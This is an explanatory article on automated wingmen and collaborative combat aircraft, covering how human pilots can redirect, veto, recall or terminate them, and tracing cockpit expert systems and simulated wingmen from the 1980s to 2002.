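# Automated wingmen and human override in military aircraft

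## What an automated wingman does and how a human can override it

An automated wingman is an aircraft, real or simulated, whose software carries out whole mission tasks in support of a human pilot, who can redirect, veto or stop it. The idea grew out of cockpit expert systems of the 1980s, and the first simulated wingmen appeared in 1995. The US Air Force calls its uncrewed jets of this kind collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). It wants 500 ready for combat by 2032 and 1,000 in all (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). Override means any human action that changes or stops what the automation is doing or is about to do, from a pilot moving a search area on a screen to a safety officer deliberately crashing the aircraft.

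Suppose a fighter pilot is heading for a stretch of coast with an uncrewed jet 50 kilometres in front. The pilot marks a box on a cockpit display and selects a search task. Software aboard the jet divides the box into parallel tracks, picks a height that suits its radar, checks the fuel and starts flying the first track without anyone steering. Ten minutes later the pilot hears of ships further north and drags the box that way. The software drops the tracks it has not yet flown, computes new ones and reports that the fuel will cover about two thirds of the new area. The pilot shrinks the box and goes back to flying the fighter.

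That sortie is invented, but flights in 2026 came close to it. In February, an F-22 pilot used a data link to command an MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics jet that stands in for future CCAs. The Avenger manoeuvred, adjusted its waypoints, flew patrols and simulated engagements on the pilot's commands, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026). In October, another F-22 pilot gave broad directives to a YFQ-44A Fury, a CCA built by Anduril, and the jet's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or software were involved, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the planning the software did.

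### Leads, wingmen, drones and missiles

A flight lead is the pilot who commands a small formation and assigns tasks to the wingmen. Wingmen hold their place in the formation, watch an assigned part of the sky, and search or shoot where the lead directs. The less experienced they are, the more closely the lead has to supervise them. *Beyond Pixie Dust* (Penney, Olsen and Deptula, 2022), a study for the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, uses this difference in experience to distinguish automation from autonomy. It compares automation to a new wingman, who follows rote rules and may not recognise a surprise, and autonomy to a veteran, who adapts the tactic and needs less supervision.

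In their example of an intercept, the uncrewed jet offsets to one side of an enemy aircraft so that it has room to swing in behind. If the enemy turns towards it early, the programmed turn no longer fits the geometry. An automated jet then flies straight on, while an autonomous one might begin its turn sooner, use height to make room, or choose a different tactic.

The rule-bound jet needs a human to step in whenever it meets conditions outside the narrow range it can handle, and somebody has to notice in time. The adaptive jet needs help less often, but Penney and colleagues concede that its behaviour, though logical, is not always predictable. This presumably makes it harder for a lead to tell a clever manoeuvre from a fault.

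Unlike an automated wingman, a remotely piloted drone depends on a ground crew to fly it over a radio link, so jamming the link leaves it without a pilot. Military Times' *Tomorrow’s ‘Top Guns’ will have uncrewed jets flying in the formation* (2022), a commentary written before the CCA prototypes flew, gave this weakness as a main reason for wanting wingmen that fly, navigate and carry out set "plays" with minimal direction. If such a wingman loses its data connection to its human controller, known as a lost link, it cannot receive new orders, but its software can keep carrying out the last ones it received.

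An automated wingman is harder to distinguish from a guided missile than it might seem, because missiles also steer themselves and some accept a new target in flight. *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), a handbook for Air Force testers, lists a smart bomb alongside uncrewed aircraft among its examples of autonomy. Unlike a missile, which makes one attack and destroys itself, a wingman can search, escort, carry missiles and then land, so a human has many more chances to change its course.

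### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

CCA software has two layers. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely by handling the autopilot, stability and manoeuvre limits. Mission autonomy turns a human's task into manoeuvres, sensor use and tactics, and passes commands to the flight autonomy. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, described the lower layer as "the basic things that make sure that the aircraft flies and it's safe". Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who leads the unit that experiments with CCAs, called the mission software "essentially the pilot in the seat".

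In the coastal search, the mission autonomy receives the order to search the box. It plans the tracks and converts them into a continuous series of commands for heading, height and speed. The flight autonomy needs no information about ships to follow these commands. It adjusts the control surfaces and engine setting within the airframe's limits.

Different companies can write the two layers. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture is a government-owned standard for the connection between them. The US Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) explains that, under this standard, the aircraft's manufacturer supplies the flight autonomy and a mission autonomy provider supplies the rest. In February 2026, a YFQ-44A flew under Shield AI's Hivemind mission software, then switched to Anduril's Lattice without landing or changing its flight software.

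A lead's ordinary commands enter at the mission layer, so they cannot correct a fault below it. The YFQ-42A, General Atomics' CCA, that crashed in April 2026 had an autopilot that miscalculated its weight and centre of gravity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. Faults in the mission layer are easier to contain. Engineers can put a simple, tested monitor between the complex software and the controls, which takes over when the aircraft is about to break a safety limit such as a minimum height. The monitor acts without a human, often faster than a human could. Livermore and Leonard recommended some form of this technique, called run-time assurance, for every test of an autonomous task.

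### Five forms of override

The mildest override is to change the task, as the pilot did by dragging the box. The mission autonomy then replans and carries on. This requires a working link and a lead who knows roughly what the wingman is doing and has attention to spare, which is difficult in a single-seat fighter. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reports that an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 for the first time in October 2025. A General Atomics vice president later admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and working its weapons is really hard, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*, which attributes the remark to another outlet. For the February 2026 flight, the team replaced the tablet set-up with software that ran on the F-22 and a purpose-made pilot interface.

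A lead can also refuse consent when the mission autonomy proposes an action, such as releasing a weapon. The jet then skips that action and, depending on its design, continues with the rest of its task, holds its position, or offers another plan. The lead needs enough information to judge the proposal and enough time to read it. Refusal works only where the designers made the software stop and wait, usually before releasing a weapon. When a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target in July 2026, Air Force Materiel Command stressed that the test had retained human oversight of the release.

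A recall ends the aircraft's mission without sacrificing the aircraft. The jet breaks off, flies to a holding point or back to base, and lands. The lead needs a link to order a recall but needs to understand very little about the problem, since a recall is sensible even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. The formation loses a sensor and some weapons, perhaps in the middle of a fight. A recall normally goes through the mission autonomy, so the flight autonomy needs its own stored route home in case the mission autonomy malfunctions. Designers can also have the aircraft start that route automatically if it loses the link.

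A person who takes the controls replaces the mission autonomy and steers the aircraft, although flight computers still translate stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. The person may be a safety pilot aboard a test aircraft, who can disconnect the software and fly by hand, or an operator at a ground station with a stick, a throttle and a fast, steady link. Either one needs time to understand the aircraft's speed, attitude and surroundings before they can steer it effectively.

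Some automated wingmen cannot be flown by hand. Anduril engineer Tyler Gavin explained in Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness* that the company deliberately gave the Fury no "stick and throttle in a box". The YFQ-42A has also flown for more than four hours on commands that a ground operator sent to its mission software, according to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*. An F-22 pilot could hardly hand-fly a second jet anyway, so if a CCA behaves oddly, the lead pilot's strongest practical response is probably to recall it.

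The last resort is to end the flight. Someone, who on a test range is usually a safety officer, sends a signal that shuts down the engine or sets the controls so that the aircraft comes down in an empty area. The signal should bypass both layers of software and go to a separate receiver, because it is most needed when the main computers have failed. The officer can decide without knowing why the aircraft is off course, using only its position, where the wreck would fall and how many seconds remain before it reaches people. The decision is irreversible, and a mistaken one destroys a working aircraft.

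### Consent, exception and the loop

Suppose the wingman's radar picks up a contact just outside its assigned area, and the mission software computes a detour to look at it. Under management by consent, the automation acts only after a human approves, so the jet stays on its track until the flight lead says yes. Under management by exception, the automation acts unless a human vetoes the action within a set time. For example, the display might show that the jet will turn in 15 seconds unless the lead vetoes the detour.

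The two rules differ in what happens when the lead doesn't answer, for example while evading a missile. Under consent, the formation doesn't get a look at the contact, while under exception, the jet leaves on a detour that no human has considered. A jammed link has the same effect, unless the designers make the countdown stop when the connection drops. Exception then works like consent whenever the lead is cut off, so this setting may matter more than which of the two names the scheme goes by.

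Requiring consent also has a weakness, because a lead who faces a stream of requests, nearly all of them sensible, may start approving them without looking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. When this happens, human approval adds delay without providing a check. How often it happens is an empirical question, and researchers have been running experiments on the two rules since the 1990s.

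In public debate, people mostly say a human is "in the loop" if the system cannot act without human input, and "on the loop" if the human watches and can step in. These labels roughly match consent and exception, but people apply them to whole aircraft, and an aircraft rarely follows one rule for everything it does. Within the same minute, the searching jet might avoid a collision with no human involved, change its route by exception and release a weapon only by consent.

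Penney and colleagues' framework rates four functions separately on a scale from 1 to 5: flying the aircraft (aviate), deciding where it goes (navigate), using sensors and weapons (mission) and working with others (teaming). The levels can change during a sortie. One of their sample aircraft rates 4 for aviating and navigating, 2 for mission and 1 for teaming. Even at level 5, where the aircraft can work out its own response to an unexpected event, it sends the flight lead a proposed course of action to approve or adjust. How capable an aircraft is therefore doesn't determine whether a human has to approve its actions.

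Livermore and Leonard went further and called arguments about levels of autonomy unhelpful for testing. In their handbook, they attribute autonomy to a particular task over a particular period, never to an entire system, and call "fully autonomous" a misnomer because every such system interacts with a human at some point. Rating each function separately addresses part of their objection but still leaves out how long the human has to respond and what the human can see.

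A US Navy demonstration shows the limits of the loop labels. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, described two real BQM-177A target drones flying under Hivemind, with a simulated F/A-18 fighter as mission lead. The lead directed the drones to defend patrol areas, and they responded according to that tasking when simulated enemy aircraft moved in. The lead was in the loop for the order to defend. Whether the lead was in the loop, on it or outside it for each response depends on what the display showed and how much time there was for a veto, details the labels don't include.

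### Overriding one's own aircraft and overriding another

Much of the evidence on override comes from pilots who switched off software in the aircraft they were sitting in. Such a pilot can feel the acceleration, see the horizon and take over the flying with a disconnect switch that is within reach and that jamming cannot block. The pilot also has a strong reason to pay attention, because a mistake that destroyed the aircraft would kill the pilot too.

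A lead pilot who overrides a wingman relies on the wingman's own messages to know what it is doing, and those messages may be seconds old or based on a faulty sensor. The override is also sent as a message, so it can arrive late or not at all. When it does arrive, software receives it and continues to fly the aircraft, so a lead who distrusts the mission autonomy often has to rely on it to carry out the correction. The lead must do all this while flying another aircraft.

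The gap widens in degraded conditions, meaning flight with failed equipment, jammed or missing communications, or incomplete or false information. A radio failure removes every override a distant lead has but barely affects a safety pilot's disconnect switch. So when a safety pilot catches a bad manoeuvre in two seconds, that is only weak evidence that a lead 50 kilometres away would have caught it.

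## Expert systems in the cockpit, 1983 to 1999

In the 1980s, designers put decision-making software into the pilot's own aircraft, where it did not depend on a radio link. They wanted it to stand in for the second crew member, who in a two-seat fighter can operate the radar, watch for threats and monitor the fuel. In a single-seat fighter, the pilot does all of this as well as flying. General Ronald Yates, who managed the F-16 programme, complained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward the Totally Integrated Airplane* that pilots received so much information from so many sources that they often did not know what to do first. Yates said the pilot "doesn't need any more sensors or switches" but something that picks out the threat to deal with now.

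DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, took up the problem as part of a much larger plan. *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed spending about $600 million over five years on chips, speech recognition, machine vision and expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules. Three military applications were meant to "pull" the research along: an autonomous vehicle, a planning aid for a carrier battle group, and a pilot's associate. Politics helped shape the list. According to the Good Science Project, a group that studies research funding, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, doubted that Congress would care much about a "technology base" without weapons to show for it. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, thought it foolish to promise specific machines by specific dates.

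The plan also gave a military reason for preferring rules to ordinary code. In a recent conflict, aircraft approached a radar designed to track them automatically, flying in groups of four and then splitting in four directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but nobody in the field could make it, and programmers at home needed several days to write new software and fly it out. DARPA expected users to be able to change an expert system's knowledge quickly when an enemy changed tactics.

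The Air Force's Wright Aeronautical Laboratory in Ohio did most of the planning for the Pilot's Associate, and development began in 1986. McDonnell Aircraft received $8.8 million for a system to help with ground attack, and Lockheed received $13.2 million for one to help with air combat. Both companies agreed to pay half the development costs because they hoped for an advantage in the competition that later produced the F-22.

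### From a stuck valve to a proposal

*Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes five cooperating programs. Situation assessment tracked the world outside the aircraft, and system status tracked the aircraft's own equipment. The tactics planner responded to immediate threats, while the mission planner worked out how those threats affected the plan the pilot had briefed before take-off. The pilot-vehicle interface connected the other four programs to the pilot. Lockheed's version also had an executive program to coordinate the others.

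Lockheed's demonstration in March 1988 included a stuck fuel valve, a change of mission plan and advice on evading a threat. If all three came at once over defended territory, the system status module would compare the fuel readings with expected values, identify the stuck valve and calculate how much fuel the engines could still reach. The mission planner would find that the briefed route home was now too long and compute a shorter one. Meanwhile, the situation assessment module would report a missile radar ahead, and the tactics planner would propose a hard turn away and flares. The interface would put the missile at the top of the display and hold the new route until the pilot had time to look at it.

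The pilot could accept or reject a proposal explicitly, do so implicitly by starting to fly it or something else, or ignore it. Major Carl Lizza, who managed the programme for the Air Force, and three colleagues described these options in a 1990 workshop paper, published in Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992). They required that ignoring a proposal have "predictable results".

In this example, the shorter route might lead past the missile site. According to the Good Science Project, Lockheed's engineers ran into such conflicts because each expert system had its own objective, so the pilot sometimes received contradictory advice. To choose between the proposals, the software had to account for what the pilot was trying to do.

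### Inferring intent without asking

A pilot dodging a missile has no time to answer questions, so the system had to infer the pilot's intentions from the controls. *Computer-aided fighter pilots* (Rouse, Geddes and Hammer, 1990) calls the plan-goal graph the key to the system. The graph links the pilot's actions to plans, and plans to the goals they serve. For example, a hard turn and a burst of flares fit a plan to evade a missile, which serves the goal of surviving.

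The software used these links in both directions. It matched each action to a plan that could explain it and marked that plan as active. It then looked up what a pilot needs to know to carry out the plan and chose displays to match. Rouse and Hammer explain in *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems* that plans also became active when the pilot accepted a proposal. A separate set of small routines, rarely more than 50 lines of code each, displayed warnings of events such as a compressor stall, whatever the pilot was doing.

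Human crews gave the designers some reason to think this could work. John Zenyuh and colleagues, who had worked on the Pilot's Associate, reported that experienced crews in two-seat tactical aircraft spoke to each other only about once every 10 to 15 seconds. They concluded that each crew member must have a model of the other that lets them do a good deal with little talk. Their paper appeared in Taylor and Reising's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1995), the proceedings of a later workshop in the same series.

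One action can fit several plans. A steep descent might begin an attack or an escape, and software that guesses wrong will remove the display the pilot needs. Rouse and Hammer give a simpler example, in which the software's model of the landing gear omits the circuit for the indicator light. If a sensor in that circuit fails, the software confidently concludes that the gear isn't locked. The consequences they list for such gaps include wrong advice, incomplete advice, and "misplaced compliance", in which the pilot follows advice that should have been overridden.

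Some of the designers also tried to estimate the pilot's workload and focus of attention, but Zenyuh's group judged the attempt a failure. The estimates depended on mental states that no cockpit instrument could measure. Pilots said they would more readily accept help triggered by something observable, so the group recommended rules such as "on final approach, landing gear should be fully extended" instead of rules such as "reduce workload". The software can check the landing gear rule and warn the pilot without having to infer why the gear is still up.

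### What the pilot settled before take-off

The associate could do some things without asking, but only if the pilot had authorised them on the ground. Pilots used a program called the Mission Support Tool to choose which tasks they would keep and which the associate would perform at each stage of the mission. Under management by consent, this was consent given in advance. It spared pilots many requests in combat, but they had to decide whether to allow an action before they knew the circumstances.

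The Wright Laboratory paper describes another drawback. The associate also took on tasks according to how busy the pilot was, so the pilot would not always know which of them was responsible for what. Lizza and colleagues left it to real-time testing to determine whether this confusion was tolerable. They also expected squadrons or flights, more than individual pilots, to choose the settings, so a pilot might fly with permissions that somebody else had picked.

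The rules for the relationship between the pilot and the software associate began with "The pilot is in charge." Controlling the associate had to take less effort than it saved, and the associate had to monitor the pilot, never the other way round. It also had to be quiet at the right times. Pilots described ordering weak backseaters to go "cold mike", meaning to continue the job in silence, and they would have treated an associate that constantly needed updating the same way.

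Zenyuh's group found that such rules become harder to state once somebody has to program them. They started with the rule that the system must never seize control from the pilot, then added an exception for saving the pilot's life. Next they narrowed the exception to cases where the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot cannot recover. The final version let the automation recover the aircraft and hold it straight and level if the recovery needed control inputs beyond the pilot's physical and mental abilities. Taylor and Reising's volume therefore contains a case for letting the aircraft override the human, even within this pilot-first tradition and two decades before automatic ground collision avoidance entered service on US fighters.

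### The demonstrations and their limits

In the March 1988 demonstration, the computers took 180 minutes to process a 30-minute mission. At that speed, a warning that should take five seconds to compute would take half a minute. The managers weren't alarmed, because they expected faster parallel computers by about 1990. In the next demonstration, in November 1989, the software handled imperfect sensor data and a more complicated mission, and some of it ran on newer machines or in faster programming languages. It was still about six times too slow, presumably because the extra knowledge in the software offset the gains in speed.

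These demonstrations tested whether the programs could work together, and they provide hardly any evidence on override. A pilot has no useful veto if the software proposes a manoeuvre too late to avoid the missile. According to the Wright Laboratory paper, the simulated missions also needed little action from the pilot. Experimental validation was to wait for a fourth demonstration, in real time and with a pilot in the loop, for which the engineers began rewriting the software in C++ in 1990.

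The programme wound down in 1991 and 1992 without putting an associate into a standard Air Force cockpit. According to the Good Science Project, the software couldn't reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict the resulting geometry, a serious gap in an air combat adviser. In 1991 the managers wrote that the design had often called for technology that didn't exist, including development tools and methods for reasoning under uncertainty and modelling pilots. They also warned that nobody had good techniques for verifying a knowledge-based system.

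Faster computers arrived, but people still had to write the rules. Rouse and Hammer describe how engineers collected the interface's first knowledge from experts on paper forms, then restructured it heavily to make the software perform, and rarely checked the changes with the experts. Later, the engineers often changed the code without writing down the expert's comments, so the code was the only record of them.

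Christopher Miller and Victor Riley of Honeywell, in Taylor and Reising's volume, called this work perhaps the largest obstacle to fielding an associate. Engineers had to write the same tactic in one form for the tactics planner and in another for the interface, and it took several of them to keep the versions consistent. New weapons also kept making the tactics out of date. Writing one new tactical plan by hand took about a week, which was no faster than the radar fix that had led DARPA to want expert systems. A Honeywell program that learned plans from pilots' behaviour in a simulator cut this to about an hour, though the team demonstrated it mainly on one part of the problem, defeating surface-to-air missile sites.

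### The Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

The US Army applied the idea to a two-seat attack and scout helicopter in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million programme. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes the Cockpit Information Manager, the part of the system that crews dealt with directly. This component kept a running model of each crew member's current tasks and rearranged the cockpit displays to suit those tasks.

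If an unexpected threat appears while the helicopter is flying towards its objective, the manager activates a task called "actions on contact". Without any request from the crew, it brings up the display pages they now need, removes navigation symbols from the map to make room for threat symbols, and zooms in on the area around the threat. It also places pop-up windows where they hide as little as possible. If the crew decides to attack, it may replace the copilot's flight page with a weapons page. The sensors don't detect small-arms fire, but the manager could still start this sequence if the crew swerved, swung its weapons round and started talking on the radio, because those actions together probably mean that the crew has come under fire.

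Each pilot had four small illuminated buttons on the instrument panel, which earlier associates had lacked. They showed in text the software's estimate of the current mission phase and of the main task of the pilot, the copilot and the software itself. If one of these was wrong, the pilot pressed its button and selected the right task. This corrected the error behind a bad display, which calling back the old page would not have done. Crews could also turn off any of the manager's behaviours before or during the mission.

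Four two-pilot crews tested the system in Boeing's full-mission simulator in February and March 1998. Each pilot first had about 11 hours of simulator training and 14 hours of classes. Each crew then flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes, half of them with the associate and half with the same advanced sensors and conventional automation but no associate. The comparison isolates the associate's effect well because the crews had advanced sensors in both conditions.

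Three of the four display behaviours reached the pass mark the researchers had set, an average of 3.5 on a five-point usefulness scale. The pilots' ratings of how often they had overridden or corrected the manager averaged between "seldom" and "now and then", with symbol selection needing the least correction. They said the manager "frequently" recognised a contact when it should have (4.15 out of 5), but sometimes announced one when they meant to carry on past the threat (2.40). It had particular trouble with deliberate attacks, which look much like a reaction to a surprise.

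Despite these mistakes, all eight pilots left every behaviour switched on throughout their full missions with the associate. Their workload scores averaged 46 points with it and 57 without, a statistically significant difference, and they rated their effectiveness more than half a point higher with it on a five-point scale. The workload questionnaire's own performance item showed no significant difference. Miller suggests that the pilots tolerated the errors because the manager was highly predictable and the buttons let them see and correct its inferences about their tasks.

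The evidence is encouraging but narrow. The override figures come from the recollections of only eight pilots, and the team was still analysing measured performance. Most importantly, the pilots were correcting only displays, while the full design would also have assigned tasks. For example, pilots could have authorised the copilot alone, the automation with the copilot's approval, or the automation alone to report an enemy sighting. The team lacked the time and money to include task assignment in the simulation, so the trial did not test the choice between requiring consent and letting the automation act alone.

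### Errors and intentions in CAMA

A German programme, the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA), dealt more openly with the difficulty any associate has in telling whether a pilot who departs from the plan has made a mistake or decided to change it. *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) describes software that compared the pilot's behaviour with two models, one based on handbooks and air traffic rules and the other on the individual pilot's habits. The software then classified any departure as an error or as intentional. If it was an error, the software warned the pilot and proposed a correction; otherwise it changed its own plan to fit.

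Here the software has to interpret the pilot's override as either a deliberate change or an error. If it classifies a deliberate change as an error, it distracts a busy pilot with unnecessary warnings. The opposite mistake seems more dangerous, because the software rebuilds the plan around the pilot's error without alerting the pilot.

Ten German Air Force transport pilots each flew a full mission three times in a Munich simulator in November 1997 and May 1998. The missions included a low-level run past missile sites to a drop zone and late changes to the exit route. CAMA proposed new routes within seconds, and the pilots could accept, modify or reject them. They rated it favourably for flight safety, mission efficiency and chances of survival. The American helicopter crews responded similarly. These ratings don't measure whether CAMA correctly distinguished errors from intentions. The team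 flew the system on a research aircraft in March 2000.

### Overriding software in one's own cockpit

Together, these programmes showed that pilots will work with an assistant that makes mistakes if they can predict what it will do and correct it quickly. Pressing a button or calling back a display page takes a helicopter pilot a few seconds. The pilot can also override the assistant by flying differently, because the software monitors the stick and switches. A distant wingman can't monitor the flight lead's controls unless its designers have that data sent over the link, and even then a turn by the lead may have nothing to do with the wingman's task.

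They didn't establish that pilots override at the right moments, and French research from the same period gives a reason to doubt it. In the Wright Laboratory proceedings, René Amalberti and Gilles Champigneux report on a four-year study of pilots flying fast, low-level missions. Just before the target, every pilot left the planned route because of a radar threat. The experts then returned to the planned line of attack, ignoring the guidance display for 10 to 30 seconds to do so. The novices followed the display's direct heading to the target, even though it took no account of tactics.

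None of the three systems was fielded as an associate. The Pilot's Associate was too slow and not skilled enough at tactics, and its rules had not been shown to be sound. The Army and German programmes were meant to demonstrate the technology, so a successful trial did not commit them to equipping a fleet. Fielding an associate would also have required maintaining its knowledge base, and Miller and Riley thought a general-purpose associate impossible to field because operators and local procedures differed too much.

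Lizza's group had also asked in 1990 whether a finished associate would make the pilot unnecessary. They generally thought it would not, and that piloted and semi-autonomous aircraft were more likely to work together. Five years later, the first simulated Automated Wingman tested that arrangement.

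## The first automated wingmen, 1995 to 2017

The first automated wingman existed only in flight simulators. By the mid-1990s, the US military could network simulators at different bases so that their pilots could fly in the same virtual airspace. There weren't enough crewed simulators to fill it, so software flew many of the other aircraft, and human players could easily tell which ones. *The Automated Wingman* (Edwards, 1995), a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology in Ohio, proposed a more convincing wingman. The pilot of the lead simulator would direct it by voice, and an expert system using fuzzy logic would control its actions.

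Unlike the Pilot's Associate, which advised pilots about the aircraft they were in, this software flew its own aircraft. Sheila Banks, one of the software's developers, had co-written an account of the Pilot's Associate in 1991. *Requirements for Intelligent Aircraft Entities in Distributed Environments*, by Stytz, Banks and Santos, describes a wingman meant to follow the flight lead's instructions, keep the lead informed of developing situations, and behave so believably that nobody could distinguish it from an aircraft flown by a human.

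### Three decision engines and a control module

The design divided decisions by urgency. A strategic decision engine continually checked which mission objectives the wingman had met and replanned to meet the rest. It passed the next objective to a tactical decision engine, which worked out a detailed course of action in real time and sent stick and throttle settings to a basic control module. That module turned the settings into flight control inputs for the simulated aircraft.

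A separate critical decision engine, which took no account of the mission, monitored the simulated world for anything about to destroy the wingman. When it detected such a danger, it took control until the danger had passed.

If the lead orders an attack on a radar site, the strategic engine adds the attack to its objectives, and the tactical engine flies the approach. If a missile then appears, the critical engine puts the aircraft into a hard turn, even if the wingman is seconds from releasing its weapon. The strategic and tactical engines keep monitoring the aircraft's state during the turn, so they have current information when they regain control. The strategic engine can then check whether the attack is still possible from the wingman's new position.

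Stytz and colleagues describe no order the lead could give to stop such a takeover, and no test for when a crisis is over. A false alarm could therefore pull the wingman out of formation at a bad moment, and the lead would have to wait. The critical engine was another reasoning program with its own knowledge base, unlike the simple monitor in run-time assurance.

The team soon reused the engines in a project to generate enemy aircraft, missile sites and jammers for pilots to train against. In *Moving Advanced Distributed Simulation into Operational Training*, Stytz, Banks and Santos write that the project's basic control module arbitrated when the engines' outputs conflicted. Survival may therefore not always have come first.

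The control module also adjusted every command to the ability of an imaginary pilot, which no designer would have it do in a real jet. The team could set the pilot's flying skill, tactical skill and awareness of the situation separately, so the same software could fly as a rookie or an ace, and a lead could practise with a poor wingman. The adjustment also applied to commands from the critical engine, so a rookie could presumably recognise a missile in time and still carry out the escape badly.

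If the lead was destroyed or the two aircraft became separated, the wingman chose its own course of action and was supposed to support the mission as far as its condition allowed. For instance, a wingman with plenty of fuel and weapons might continue to the target, while a damaged one might go home. This gave the software a lot of authority, but a wrong choice in a simulator only meant running the simulation again. The paper doesn't discuss what the wingman should do if the radio fails while the lead is still flying alongside, when the lead may want something different from what the software infers.

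### Fuzzy logic and incomplete data

An ordinary rule needs a cut-off for a word like "near". If the cut-off is 25 kilometres, a program reacts fully to a threat at 24.9 kilometres and not at all to one at 25.1. Fuzzy logic instead lets a statement be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Stytz and colleagues give the example of a teal board, which might be blue to degree 0.6 and green to degree 0.4. These degrees measure how well each word fits the board's colour. They aren't probabilities, since everyone can see what colour the board is.

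Suppose that "near" is true to degree 1 for a threat within 18 kilometres and to degree 0 beyond 48, and that the degree falls steadily in between. A threat at 30 kilometres is then near to degree (48 − 30) / (48 − 18) = 0.6. Suppose also that the degree of "closing" rises steadily from 0 at no closing speed to 1 at 250 metres per second. If the same threat is approaching at 100 metres per second, it is closing to degree 0.4.

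The next step is to apply rules to these degrees. Stytz and colleagues don't specify how their wingman combined them, so this example uses the most common method, in which "and" takes the smaller of two degrees and "not" subtracts a degree from 1.

| Rule | Strength of the rule | Turn away from the threat |
|---|---|---|
| If the threat is near and closing, evade | min(0.6, 0.4) = 0.4 | 90° |
| If it is near and not closing, edge away and keep watching | min(0.6, 0.6) = 0.6 | 30° |
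| If it is not near, stay on course | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0° |

If the designer wants a single action, the wingman edges away and keeps watching, because that rule is the strongest. The designer can also blend the rules by weighting each turn by its rule's strength. The blended turn is (0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0) / (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.4), or about 39 degrees. If the threat then speeds up until it counts as "closing" to degree 0.7, evasion becomes the strongest rule and the blended turn tightens to about 48 degrees.

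If jamming hides the threat's speed, a conventional rule that needs both range and speed can't be applied. A fuzzy program can assign "closing" a neutral 0.5 and still get a turn of about 43 degrees, a reasonable response while waiting for better data. The team wanted this kind of tolerance throughout the system. Its planner could treat a goal as achieved even if some steps towards it had only partly succeeded, and the design called for a limit on the time and information spent on each decision, so that the wingman always had some answer ready.

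False data are more dangerous than missing data. If the jammer makes the threat appear to be 60 kilometres away, "near" drops to 0, the rule for staying on course rises to full strength, and the wingman doesn't turn. Nothing in the calculation shows that the range is wrong. The team found that fuzzy logic could perform poorly in some circumstances even without bad data, and later combined it with a search through possible moves and countermoves.

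### What the team built and what it only specified

Stytz and colleagues set four main requirements. The software had to be easy to modify, represent aircraft and people accurately, adapt its decisions to the time and information available, and learn from experience. Their design addressed the first three. They hadn't attempted learning, because it would need another program to judge the results of each decision and change the knowledge base during the simulation.

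Little published testing shows whether the design met its requirements. Edwards's thesis of December 1995 described an implementation still in progress. A year later, *A Software Architecture for Computer Generated Forces in Complex Distributed Virtual Environments* (Zurita, 1996) presented results from a working application called the Fuzzy Wingman. *A Domain Independent Framework for Developing Knowledge Based Computer Generated Forces* (Benslay, 1996) contributed a way to turn diagrams of a pilot's knowledge into fuzzy controllers and a method for making time-critical decisions. Stytz and colleagues report no trial in which pilots tried to tell the wingman from a human, and no count of how often it followed an order correctly.

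They also set a modest standard for certification. A wingman had to behave credibly in a set of test scenarios, though they noted that this would not prove its software correct or its behaviour credible in every situation. This was probably as much as anyone could promise for software of this kind, but passing the tests would reveal little about how the wingman would behave in the unusual situations where a lead most needs to step in.

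The 1996 design required the software to be unpredictable, because trainees who learned its habits would beat it by exploiting them instead of using sound tactics. That makes sense for an opponent but is awkward for a wingman, because a human lead has to anticipate a wingman's behaviour to notice when it is going wrong. The helicopter crews who tested the Army's cockpit associate in 1998 seem to have tolerated its mistakes largely because it was predictable. A good wingman has to be predictable to its lead but not to the enemy, and the 1996 design didn't make that distinction.

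### Wingmen built from plans and goals

Agent Oriented Software, an Australian company, focused on how the pilot would give instructions. *The automated wingman* (Wallis, Rönnquist and colleagues, 2002) used a model of decision-making made up of beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are what the software currently treats as true, desires are the outcomes it should bring about, and intentions are the plans it has committed to. The model was attractive because people already explain behaviour in these terms, so a fighter pilot could read a plan and see whether it made sense.

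An expert pilot and a specialist programmer normally still had to write the plans together. The company wanted the pilot to do this without the programmer, by choosing from ready-made tactical behaviours and sensor events and combining them into a plan during the mission. For example, a pilot might tell the wingman to patrol a line, identify any radar contact, and rejoin the formation if the contact is hostile. "Common-sense background behaviour" would cover what the plan left out, presumably including avoiding terrain.

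This lets the lead pilot override the wingman with unusual precision, changing one condition in the plan and leaving the rest alone. The pilot can also decide in advance how the wingman should respond to an event, which is useful if the radio later fails. But writing even a simple program is difficult while flying a fighter, and the wingman will carry out the plan as written even if a condition is missing. Wallis and colleagues called their work a first step towards letting pilots do without the programmer.

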